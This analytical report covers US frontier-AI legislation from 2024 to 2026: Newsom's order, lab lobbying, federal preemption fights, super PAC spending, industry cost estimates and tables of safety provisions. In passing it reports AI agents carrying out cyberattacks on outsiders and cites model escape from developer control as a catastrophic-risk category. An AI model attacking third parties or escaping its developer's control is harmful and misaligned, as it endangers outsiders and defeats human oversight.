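Newsom's order revived SB 1047's methods of checking on developers but not its duty of care, which would have made them liable for carelessness. He also abandoned part of his 2024 reasoning without saying so. He had objected that SB 1047 covered large models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, but all four changes in his order concern frontier models or their developers, regardless of use. He cited California's share of the world's top AI companies in both documents, following it with a warning about curtailing innovation in the 2024 veto message and using it to introduce the case for more oversight in the 2026 order.

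One recommendation, which had no counterpart in SB 1047, would let the state limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. It would also make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research.

### How companies responded

Anthropic and OpenAI both said in September that they would commit to third-party monitoring. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*, Anthropic wrote to Newsom in late October that California should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk. Two years earlier, the company had objected to SB 1047 letting the state seek court orders before any harm occurred. The powers differ, since SB 1047's covered any violation of the bill, including an inadequate safety plan, but Anthropic had clearly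 become more willing to let the state act before a disaster.

Anthropic also welcomed the November recommendations. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, its chief global affairs officer and a leader of Newsom's earlier expert group, said the company was encouraged that they advanced the discussion of independent evaluation. This did not commit Anthropic to the more intrusive proposals, such as shutdown orders or limits on automated research.

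In the same week, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, seeking to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. The state did not need a new frontier law to sue a developer after harm had occurred, but the suit does not give it the advance warning or the power to intervene that the recommendations call for.

Some difficult choices are still open. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. To address this, the recommendations suggest that legislators consider having state officials assign evaluations instead of letting companies choose their auditors. In reactions collected in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praised the report but noted that it leaves the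 legislature to decide who selects and pays the evaluators.

AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, agreed with the report that heavy spending on AI research should qualify a company as a large developer regardless of its revenue. That change would close the gap in SB 53 for well-funded labs with few sales. AVERI also wanted Newsom to call a special session, an idea he had raised in September.

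By early December neither the order nor the recommendations had produced binding rules for developers. Legislators were due to return on December 7, when they could introduce new bills. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, promised to write standards, independent verification and "real shutdown authority" into law.

### What moved the labs

Anthropic's record offers the best evidence of conviction. Amodei called for binding tests in June, three months before the September panic, and Anthropic then backed a Massachusetts duty that no state had yet imposed and that Google and OpenAI resisted. Those positions are harder to explain as a company accepting rules it already followed. Self-interest could also explain them, since a lab that already invites outside evaluators would have to change little under such a law, while rivals that do less would have to catch up. Anthropic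 also asked for court powers only after its own agents had attacked outsiders, when refusing stricter oversight would have been awkward.

Public pressure explains the timing of OpenAI's California endorsements better than it explains the company's support for audits. OpenAI backed the Illinois audit requirement in May, before the summer's hack. It publicly supported SB 813 and AB 1405 only after the hack, on the day Newsom signed them, which was too late to affect the outcome. Endorsing a bill on signing day is easy, though OpenAI may have helped in private before then.

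A wish to limit compliance work fits OpenAI's positions most consistently. Lehane's three elements were all duties that OpenAI already faced in at least one state, so another matching law would add little to its work. It supported two California laws that required nothing of it, and resisted a Massachusetts proposal that would have brought in evaluators every four months. Lehane's 2025 letter had also asked California to accept compliance with rules elsewhere in place of its own. A company could want to avoid duplicate rules in good faith, since duplicate paperwork takes time away from safety work, but the Massachusetts evaluations would not have duplicated any existing state duty.

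The November recommendations will be a harder test for both companies because they include state-assigned evaluators, emergency shutdown orders and limits on automated research, which all go beyond Lehane's list and which no state requires yet. If a lab supports these measures in a committee hearing, while legislators can still change the text, that will be better evidence of its motives than any statement made so far in California.

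## Federal preemption and election spending, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's strategy of reverse federalism, in which states pass matching laws, was meant to end with Congress adopting the common rules and overriding the state versions. Other companies wanted Congress to override the states much sooner. Their allies in Congress and the White House tried repeatedly from 2025 but had not succeeded by early December 2026. Over that time, the proposals changed from a ten-year ban on state rules, with no federal rules to replace them, to bills that would leave stronger state laws in force.

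### Why companies turned to Congress

Technology companies weakened many of the state bills they fought, but the results did not last. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Wiener introduced SB 53. Connecticut's 2024 bill died, but legislators passed another two years later. California and New York dropped audit requirements from their bills, but Illinois later enacted them. Only a federal law that overrides state laws would end this cycle.

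The number of bills also worried companies. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA published the count alongside an estimate of how much preemption would save the federal government. A company selling nationwide has to monitor all the bills, even though only about one in nine passed.

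The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found from earlier preemption fights that Congress does not usually override state law without a federal replacement. A deal is most likely when an industry fears multiplying state requirements more than any single federal rule. The frontier labs fit this description well. They already had to publish safety frameworks in California, so a similar federal duty would add little to their obligations. Startup investors had less to gain from such a deal, because most of their companies fell below the state thresholds for frontier developers.

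### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, without adding federal safety rules. The Financial Times reported the next month that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt the ban. It would have prevented Colorado from enforcing its law on automated decisions and New York from enforcing the RAISE Act, which its legislature passed that June.

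Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the moratorium in an op-ed, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" (quoted in Weinberg, *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*). Critics replied in Reason that state rules would be worse than he suggested. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said the leading state proposals went well beyond transparency and included audits, algorithmic assessments and criminal penalties. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, supported a national transparency rule but thought 50 state versions could make AI models harder to understand.

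On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted with the majority, so the tally is a poor measure of how many senators favored state regulation. It does show that almost none would defend a ban on state laws that put nothing in their place.

Republicans tried again on November 20, seeking to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Bullock (2025) noted in *AI Federalism* that they had not published the wording. The final bill did not include preemption.

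### The executive order and the White House framework

By then President Trump had adopted the industry's vocabulary. He called for one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to deny states with "onerous" AI laws the part of federal broadband funding not spent on building networks.

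An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself, but it could help persuade a court to strike one down or make a governor weigh federal broadband grants against a state law. xAI benefited most visibly, because the Justice Department joined its lawsuit against Colorado four months after the order. The threat to withhold broadband money had a less obvious effect, since New York, Connecticut, Illinois and California all enacted AI laws in 2026.

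The order also led to three pages of recommendations for Congress, which the White House published on March 20, 2026. A speaker in a discussion published by Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) described them as very broad preemption "combined with very little in the way of federal policy." CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said the framework underscored the urgency of American leadership in AI, but added that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge." CCIA seems to have worried about what a federal standard might require as well as about differences between state laws.

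The law firm Morgan Lewis advised that a Senate bill would probably need some Democratic votes, and that Democrats were more open to targeted federal safeguards than to broad preemption. Anthropic also resisted the White House's approach, urging Congress on June 10 not to block state AI rules without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026).

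### The FRONTIER Act, from ceiling to floor

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, according to the Institute for Law & AI. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who said she was motivated by the announcement of the Anthropic model Mythos's hacking abilities. In June 2026 they released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years but apparently left states free to regulate how people use AI, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Colorado, for example, could have kept its rules on automated decisions.

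OpenAI's Lehane called the two legislators' work "a productive step forward" and thought many of its provisions deserved support. Safety and consumer groups objected. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that preempting state laws would be a "generational mistake" and that the bill would turn a floor for regulation into a ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, also disliked the clause. He thought independent state legislatures would address problems a single regulator would miss. He wanted Congress to set a minimum and let states go further.

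Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier-safety part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The bill covered developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office quoted praise for the bill from nine organizations, which did not include CCIA.

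Published accounts differ on whether this approach would override existing state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* suggested that the June draft would not override Illinois's SB 315. Hashim's (2026) *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* said that the July bill would override SB 315 and the California and New York laws. The two texts differ, and the word "new" in the July version is open to interpretation. A developer could have argued that Illinois's audit duty was new because it begins in 2028, while Illinois could have argued that it predated the federal act.

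Senators were negotiating separately. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that combined preemption with a duty of care. According to a Newsquawk (2026) headline citing anonymous sources in Punchbowl, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold.

On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that replaced ceiling preemption with floor preemption, so that more protective state laws would survive. Democrats had by then won a majority in the next House, which probably strengthened her position. As of November 29 she had not released the full text, and its wording will affect which state laws remain in force. New York, for example, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. If a federal law set a 48-hour deadline but covered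 fewer kinds of incident, a court might have to decide which law was more protective.

Floor preemption gives companies much less than they had sought because they would still have to follow each stricter state law. As of December 4, none of the three major frontier bills in Congress overrode stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The White House had also shifted, giving frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

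### Which state laws would survive?

OpenAI and Anthropic each published federal proposals in June 2026. Both said they would accept preemption only alongside federal safety rules, but they disagreed about how much state law it should override.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated June 2, proposed yearly independent audits, incident reports and mandatory federal tests of the most capable models before release. The federal testers could recommend safeguards but not block a model. Under the proposal, such a framework would override state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks" once Congress adopted it. States would keep authority over subjects such as youth protection, electricity policy and AI education.

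Anthropic (2026) set a stricter condition in its *Advanced AI Framework*, arguing that Congress should override state laws only if the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the company's own proposal. Even then, federal law would displace only state rules on the specific functions Congress had expressly taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators. Under the proposal, courts would resolve doubtful cases in favor of the states, and people would keep their right to sue under state law.

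The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, overrode more. The table compares the three proposals.

| Kind of state law | OpenAI's blueprint, June | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, audits and incident reports for frontier models | Overridden once a comprehensive federal framework exists | Overridden only where Congress takes over that function with a strong enough law | Overridden |
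| Power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Not mentioned, but probably overridden | Survives unless Congress takes over that function | Overridden, for state legislatures and courts |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Unclear | Survives | Survives |
| Lawsuits over harm | No blanket protection for developers; state claims not mentioned | Survive | Common-law liability survives |
| Child safety | Survives | Survives | Survives |
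| Discrimination by automated decision software | Not mentioned, but outside the overridden category | Survives | Civil-rights laws survive |

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over a Massachusetts proposal to require independent evaluations every four months. OpenAI opposed the proposal, and its blueprint would have overridden the requirement as soon as a federal framework passed. Anthropic supported the proposal, and its June framework would have preserved the requirement unless Congress adopted a testing regime at least as strong as Anthropic's own. But the October draft would have overridden state laws on third-party evaluation, including the requirement Anthropic was supporting in Massachusetts.

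### The criticism of Anthropic's draft

Safety advocates objected to what the draft offered in exchange for preempting the state laws. Evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department and could certify their own qualifications. The labs could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the result. Bullock said such auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Anthropic's June framework had warned against "evaluator shopping" and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign them to companies at random.

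The draft also made it difficult for the government to stop a dangerous model. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored California's frontier bills, said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that the judge would not have to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

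If an evaluator found that a new model gave useful help with making a pathogen, but nobody had yet tried to use it that way, Commerce might struggle to prove that the danger was imminent. A state could not step in, and the federal agency could not write stricter rules later. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes frontier AI audits, argued that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

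Anthropic initially defended the text. A spokesperson said it represented the proposals in the June framework and called them "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Stanciuc and Hashim reported that days later Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

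In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Cimino said the new version would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down its models. He said the company had included preemption because some members of Congress would not pass a bill that did not constrain regulation. He defended a meaningful standard of proof for blocking models but agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Anthropic's letter to Newsom in late October, which supported letting California ask a court to block risky models, is more consistent with his statement than with the leaked draft.

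Imprecise drafting could explain an overly broad list of overridden laws, but not the weak evaluator rules. Those rules left the draft short of the standard that Anthropic had said a federal law must meet before overriding the states. Cimino said the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz replied that a company circulating a bill is showing what it would accept, and that this one put Anthropic's business interests first. Hashim suggested, more sympathetically, that Anthropic feared abuse by an administration that had already targeted it. Both motives could have played a part, and either would produce a bill that protects developers from the government.

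### Super PACs and the Bores primary

Companies and their executives also spent on congressional elections. Much of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with the candidates they support. Leading the Future favors lighter regulation, and its donors include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. By June 2026 it had raised more than $100 million and taken sides in nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side.

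Fortune (2026) reported that AI-related super PACs had spent more than $50 million by late June. Groups favoring stronger safety rules had spent nearly $28 million, and groups opposing such rules had spent $22 million. Spending by Brockman and Lonsdale is evidence of their own views, but not necessarily of their companies' positions.

The two sides met directly in one race, the June 23 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in the House. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, was a candidate, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Estimates of the total AI money in the race vary:

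| Source | For Bores | Against Bores |
|---|---|---|
| West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* | About $11 million, from Public First Action | $8 million |
| AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, summarizing The Verge | $19.26 million, from several groups with Anthropic ties | $8.15 million |

The second count is probably larger because it includes more groups. By that count, Bores's supporters in the AI debate outspent his opponents by more than two to one, but he lost to Micah Lasher, 35.0% to 39.1%.

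Leading the Future could claim a victory, but too many other factors influenced the race to conclude that its money decided the result. Lasher was the retiring incumbent's chosen successor, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the winner was not an opponent of AI regulation. Adam Kovacevich, head of the industry group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that it was still early to call either side's strategy a success or a failure.

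The primary is even less useful for judging whether the spending influenced bills, because Hochul had signed the final RAISE Act in March, three months earlier. Deterrence is the more plausible effect. Newsday (2026) reported Bores's warning that the spending would discourage other state legislators and members of Congress from regulating AI. Deterrence is hard to detect because a legislator who decides not to introduce a bill leaves no vote or amendment to examine.

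The bills that passed are evidence against a strong deterrent effect from election spending. The Illinois House approved SB 315 by 110 to 0 in May, while Leading the Future was attacking Bores, and California enacted its auditing laws after he lost. Illinois and California legislators may have felt safer because the super PAC had not threatened them personally. A sponsor dropping a clause after a group threatened to spend money against them would be better evidence of influence. The money spent on Bores's behalf did not stop him from publicly criticizing Anthropic's draft bill in October.

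### Does Anthropic want rules that burden its rivals?

Anthropic's support for regulation has also led to accusations of *regulatory capture*, in which a company shapes rules for its own benefit. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would hurt startups. Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Cesar Fernandez, the company's head of state and local government relations, has similarly said it is hard to imagine a startup crossing that threshold.

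The reply is convincing for most startups, which use or adapt other companies' models, but less so for the few well-funded firms that might become Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic's June framework would cover developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, even if they have no sales. The spending test has a safety reason, since it would close SB 53's gap for well-funded labs with little revenue. The framework would also lower the computation threshold from the 10^26 operations in most state laws to 10^25, though only for companies that also meet its revenue or spending test.

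Compliance would also take a larger share of revenue from smaller covered companies. If the required reports and evaluations cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales, but about 0.02% for Anthropic at its May 2026 revenue rate. Anthropic would have a further advantage because it already publishes many of the documents it wants to make mandatory. However, OpenAI and Google do too, and Anthropic's proposals would put those larger rivals under the same duties.

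The leaked draft weakens the accusation that the company is using regulation to burden its rivals. Rules that let evaluators certify themselves and make a dangerous model hard to block would burden rivals little. The draft fits a different kind of self-interest, in which a company accepts modest federal duties to escape stricter state ones. Anthropic's support for the stricter Massachusetts evaluations is evidence against that motive. The revised preemption language that Cimino promised will show more clearly which state laws the company would accept.

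## The recurring arguments and the fate of each safety provision

Opponents of state AI bills made much the same economic predictions in every capitol, and later in Congress. They said differing state laws would cost the economy enormous sums, startups would suffer most, and companies would leave the strictest states or withhold products there. Industry groups have published figures for the first two predictions, but most depend on assumptions the groups chose.

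### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

In November 2025, while Republicans were trying to add preemption to the defense bill, CCIA estimated that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, divides the sum into $561 billion in extra tax revenue and $39 billion in savings on government contracts.

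To estimate the tax revenue, Wagener started with a Penn Wharton forecast that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion that year. He multiplied each year's gain by 17.3%, the share of GDP that the federal government usually collects, and credited the whole result to preemption. That is correct only if AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years with state laws in force. Wagener himself wrote only that state laws would push "most" of AI's benefits beyond the ten-year period, and he gave no evidence for that share. If state laws cost the economy a tenth of AI's gains, the same method would give $56 billion.

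For the contracts, Wagener took CCIA's own finding that AI makes its users 15% more productive and assumed that uniform rules would increase adoption at professional-services contractors by 20%. He multiplied the two to get a 3% saving on $1.3 trillion of contracts. That calculation is correct only if 20 more workers in every 100 start using AI. If half already use it and uniform rules raise that number by a fifth, only 10 more in every 100 would start, and the saving would be about $20 billion.

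In another CCIA article, Wagener put the total saving at up to $269 billion, less than half the $600 billion figure. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the higher number is based on CCIA's own assumptions, not an independent estimate.

### How much do the state laws differ?

CCIA also assumes that state laws conflict with one another. Its count of 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 uses data last updated on July 10, before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, so it omits the law that mattered most to frontier labs. Many state bills have little to do with those labs. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a CCIA press release, lists bills on chatbots, watermarking and digital replicas of people alongside those on AI safety.

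The three frontier laws differ very little. The law firm DWT called them a de facto national standard. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says programs built for California and New York should need "only modest adjustments" for Illinois, apart from the audits. Where the laws differ, a company can usually satisfy all three by following the strictest. For example, a developer that reports an incident within 72 hours, as New York requires, has also met California's 15-day deadline.

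The complaint is stronger for software that makes decisions about people. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in its *Colorado ADMT Comments* that the key definitions in Colorado's replacement law are broader than those in California, Connecticut and the European Union.

### The Colorado job losses

Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber, said that Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, would mean 40,000 fewer jobs in the state by 2030. The figure came from the Common Sense Institute (2025), a Colorado research group that ran several scenarios through REMI, a commercial model of regional economies.

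| What the institute assumed | Colorado jobs lost or not created, 2030 |
|---|---|
| Growth in venture capital investment falls by 17% | 328 |
| Growth in venture capital investment falls by 39.6% | 764 |
| Employers shift spending to comply with rules on hiring and other staff decisions | 1,480 |
| The technology sector contributes about 40% less to economic growth | 30,359 |
| Production costs rise by 1% in six industries | About 40,000 |

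The last scenario produced the Chamber's number. The institute chose a 1% cost increase to show that even a small burden could do serious damage, and did not estimate that the law would raise costs by that much. Crenshaw and Richards then described the 1% as a decline in productivity that the institute "projects", and extended it to the whole country to get a loss of up to 713,000 jobs. The six industries included finance and insurance, although the law treated many banks and insurers as already compliant.

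The institute's estimate for staff decisions is closer to an actual compliance cost. The institute cited average human resources spending of $2,810 per employee, 8.4% of it on technology, and thought the law might raise technology spending by 5% to 10%, or $12 to $24 per employee a year.

The technology-sector scenarios are based on research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. One study found that the average European venture deal raised 39.6% less after the GDPR took effect. The institute estimated that the same drop in Colorado's venture capital would eliminate 764 jobs. It then applied roughly the same percentage to the whole technology sector's contribution to growth, which multiplied the estimated loss by 40. It gave no evidence that a fall in venture funding would shrink the whole sector by the same proportion.

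None of these estimates includes any benefit from preventing discrimination. Nobody can check them against actual results, because Colorado repealed the law before it took effect.

### Startups and compliance costs

There is a sound economic argument that regulation can favor large companies. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) explains that compliance has substantial fixed costs, which large firms can spread over more sales. The paper adds that established firms may lobby for rules that keep competitors out. The Common Sense Institute's best evidence comes from the GDPR. One study it cites found that the number of new mobile apps halved shortly after the rules took effect.

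The GDPR covers firms of every size, whereas the frontier laws exempt nearly all startups. The concern about small firms applies better to Colorado's replacement law, which has no small-business exemption, although its duties are lighter than the 2024 law's.

The U.S. Chamber's figures for small businesses are weak evidence about the effects of AI laws specifically. Crenshaw and Richards wrote that California's rules on automated decisions would cost small businesses nearly $16,000 a year, but that figure also includes new privacy and cybersecurity requirements. They worried about a local coffee shop, although the California rules cover only businesses above certain sizes. They also reported that a third of small businesses expected to scale down their use of AI if they had to follow rules like Colorado's and California's, but most of the owners making that prediction had never had to comply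 with such a law.

### Have firms left or withheld products?

CCIA predicted that contractors would have to avoid entire states but named no contractor that had done so. In August 2025 the Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2025) warned, also without an example, that shared liability would seriously harm the state's business climate. Chamber of Progress told Colorado officials that the 2024 law had already created "significant uncertainty" for technology firms. That is believable, but it is not evidence that any firm left. According to the Common Sense Institute, Colorado ranked fifth among the states for venture capital funding in 2024, the year Governor Polis signed the law. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the law's duties were still more than a year from taking effect.

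The clearest cases of withheld products come from Illinois's biometric privacy law. In 2018 Google left Illinois out when it launched an app feature that matched users' selfies to faces in paintings, and Sony did not sell Aibo, its face-recognizing robot dog, there. Both were minor products, and both companies risked lawsuits from individual users, who have no right to sue under the frontier laws.

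As with SB 1047, moving its head office would do little to help a frontier lab avoid the New York and Illinois laws. New York's law applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates in the state, wherever the company is based, and Illinois's registration rule works the same way. To avoid the laws of California, New York and Illinois, a lab would have to give up its customers in those states, which have about a fifth of the country's population. Latham & Watkins advised developers to start looking for auditors and did not suggest that they keep models out of Illinois.

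### What happened to each provision

The table follows seven provisions through the five main frontier texts in the order legislatures passed them. The labels compare each text with SB 1047 as the California legislature passed it. "Restored" means the laws in between had left the provision out. The wording of SB 1047 comes from AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation.

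| Provision | SB 1047, 2024 | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | SB 315, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release ban and duty of care | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable; reasonable care | Kept: same ban, with "appropriate safeguards" | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Liability under the act | State can recover damages and get court orders | Weakened: court orders but no damages | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
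| Shutdown capability | Required for models the developer controls | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Restored: yearly from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, including incidents that only raise the risk | Kept | Weakened: 15 days, mostly after death or injury | Weakened: 72 hours, mostly after death or injury | Weakened: same as New York |
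| Whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors and advisers who work on risk | Dropped | Weakened: safety staff only | Dropped | Weakened: safety staff only |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | Kept at a similar level: $10 million, then $30 million | Weakened: $1 million | Weakened: $1 million, then $3 million | Weakened: $1 million, then $3 million |

Every enacted law requires companies to disclose information, but none specifies when a company must not release a model. All of them still allow ordinary lawsuits over harm, so "dropped" in the liability row means only that the act adds nothing to existing liability law.

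The loss of injunctions has attracted less attention than the loss of the release ban. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act both let the attorney general ask a judge for an injunction. The enforcement clauses of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act mention only civil penalties. A state that learned of a dangerous release in advance would need another law to stop it.

SB 1047's penalties look the heaviest for expensive models, but the first version of the RAISE Act did not limit fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. New York could have fined a company for an inadequate safety plan before anything went wrong.

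Illinois restored audits in a weaker form. Under SB 1047, auditors would have checked compliance with requirements that included the duty of care and the release ban, neither of which is in Illinois law. California's Government Operations Agency would also have written binding rules for audits, and the state could have fined auditors who recklessly broke them. Illinois went further on one point by banning financial ties between auditors and developers, a matter SB 1047 left to later regulations.

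### One developer under five laws

Suppose a company with no parent or affiliates had $300 million in revenue last year. It trains a general-purpose model using 2 × 10^26 operations, and the final training run costs $150 million at market prices. The model exceeds the computation threshold in all five texts. It also exceeds the $100 million cost threshold in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, but the company falls below the $500 million revenue threshold in the three enacted laws.

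| Duty | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Keep detailed records of safety tests | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Hire an outside auditor | Yes | No | No | No | No |
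| Publish basic facts about the model | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | No | Safety staff | No | Safety staff |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $15 million | $10 million | None | None | Probably none |

SB 1047 would have placed every major duty on this company, and the first version of the RAISE Act would have imposed most of them. The enacted laws mainly require it to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The fines in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act apply only to large frontier developers, so neither state could fine the company for breaking these rules. A safety employee it mistreated could still sue in California.

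It is less certain whether the Illinois penalties cover this company. DWT wrote that they mirror New York's, which would exclude it, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the fines without limiting them to large developers.

The revenue test can cover companies that the cost test would miss. A company with $600 million in revenue might train an equally large model for $80 million because it uses cheaper chips. Neither SB 1047 nor the first RAISE Act would have covered that model, but all three enacted laws place their full duties on the company. The cost test would also have exempted more models as computing became cheaper, and SB 1047 would have raised its $100 million threshold every year with inflation.

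California legislators knew that a revenue test would miss developers like the one in this example. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes their finding that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions.

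### Did lobbying cause the changes?

Industry groups asked for many of the changes in these tables, but legislators may have made them for other reasons. Researchers have studied the same problem in federal policy. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared federal rules before and after public comment and found that agencies tended to change them in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction other groups wanted. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines how public comments bring evidence to AI regulators. State legislatures are harder to study this way because they have no single public file of everyone's requests.

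Timing mostly helps to rule out causes. CCIA's opposition to Colorado's 2024 law, for example, cannot have changed the text, because CCIA registered it after Polis had signed the bill. Timing cannot show who persuaded Senator Wiener to drop SB 53's audits, because the order of events would be the same whether the associations or Newsom's staff had insisted on it.

Matching language is better evidence, especially if a request is unusual and the change follows quickly, as with Anthropic's requests on SB 1047. But similar wording can come from an older bill. SB 315 requires auditors to assess a developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". The drafters probably borrowed this wording from SB 1047, which has nearly the same words, though Anthropic's role in negotiating amendments to SB 315 could suggest that it wrote the clause.

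A long list of requests will match some changes by chance, so the number that failed also matters. Wiener refused several of Anthropic's requests on SB 1047, and while narrowing SB 53 he also made one definition stricter. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July version set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The enacted law lowered it to more than 50, a change no association had publicly requested.

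Officials' stated reasons help only when they explain the particular change. Governor Hochul complained that the first RAISE Act was not specific enough, but that does not explain the lower fines. Officials gave no public reason for some changes, such as the higher revenue threshold in SB 53.

Industry associations opposed audits in California, New York and Illinois, but only Illinois kept them. Illinois differed in at least two ways. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported, and there is no public sign that Governor Pritzker pressed for weaker text, as Governor Hochul did in New York. Either difference could have saved the audits, but three states are too few to tell which mattered more.

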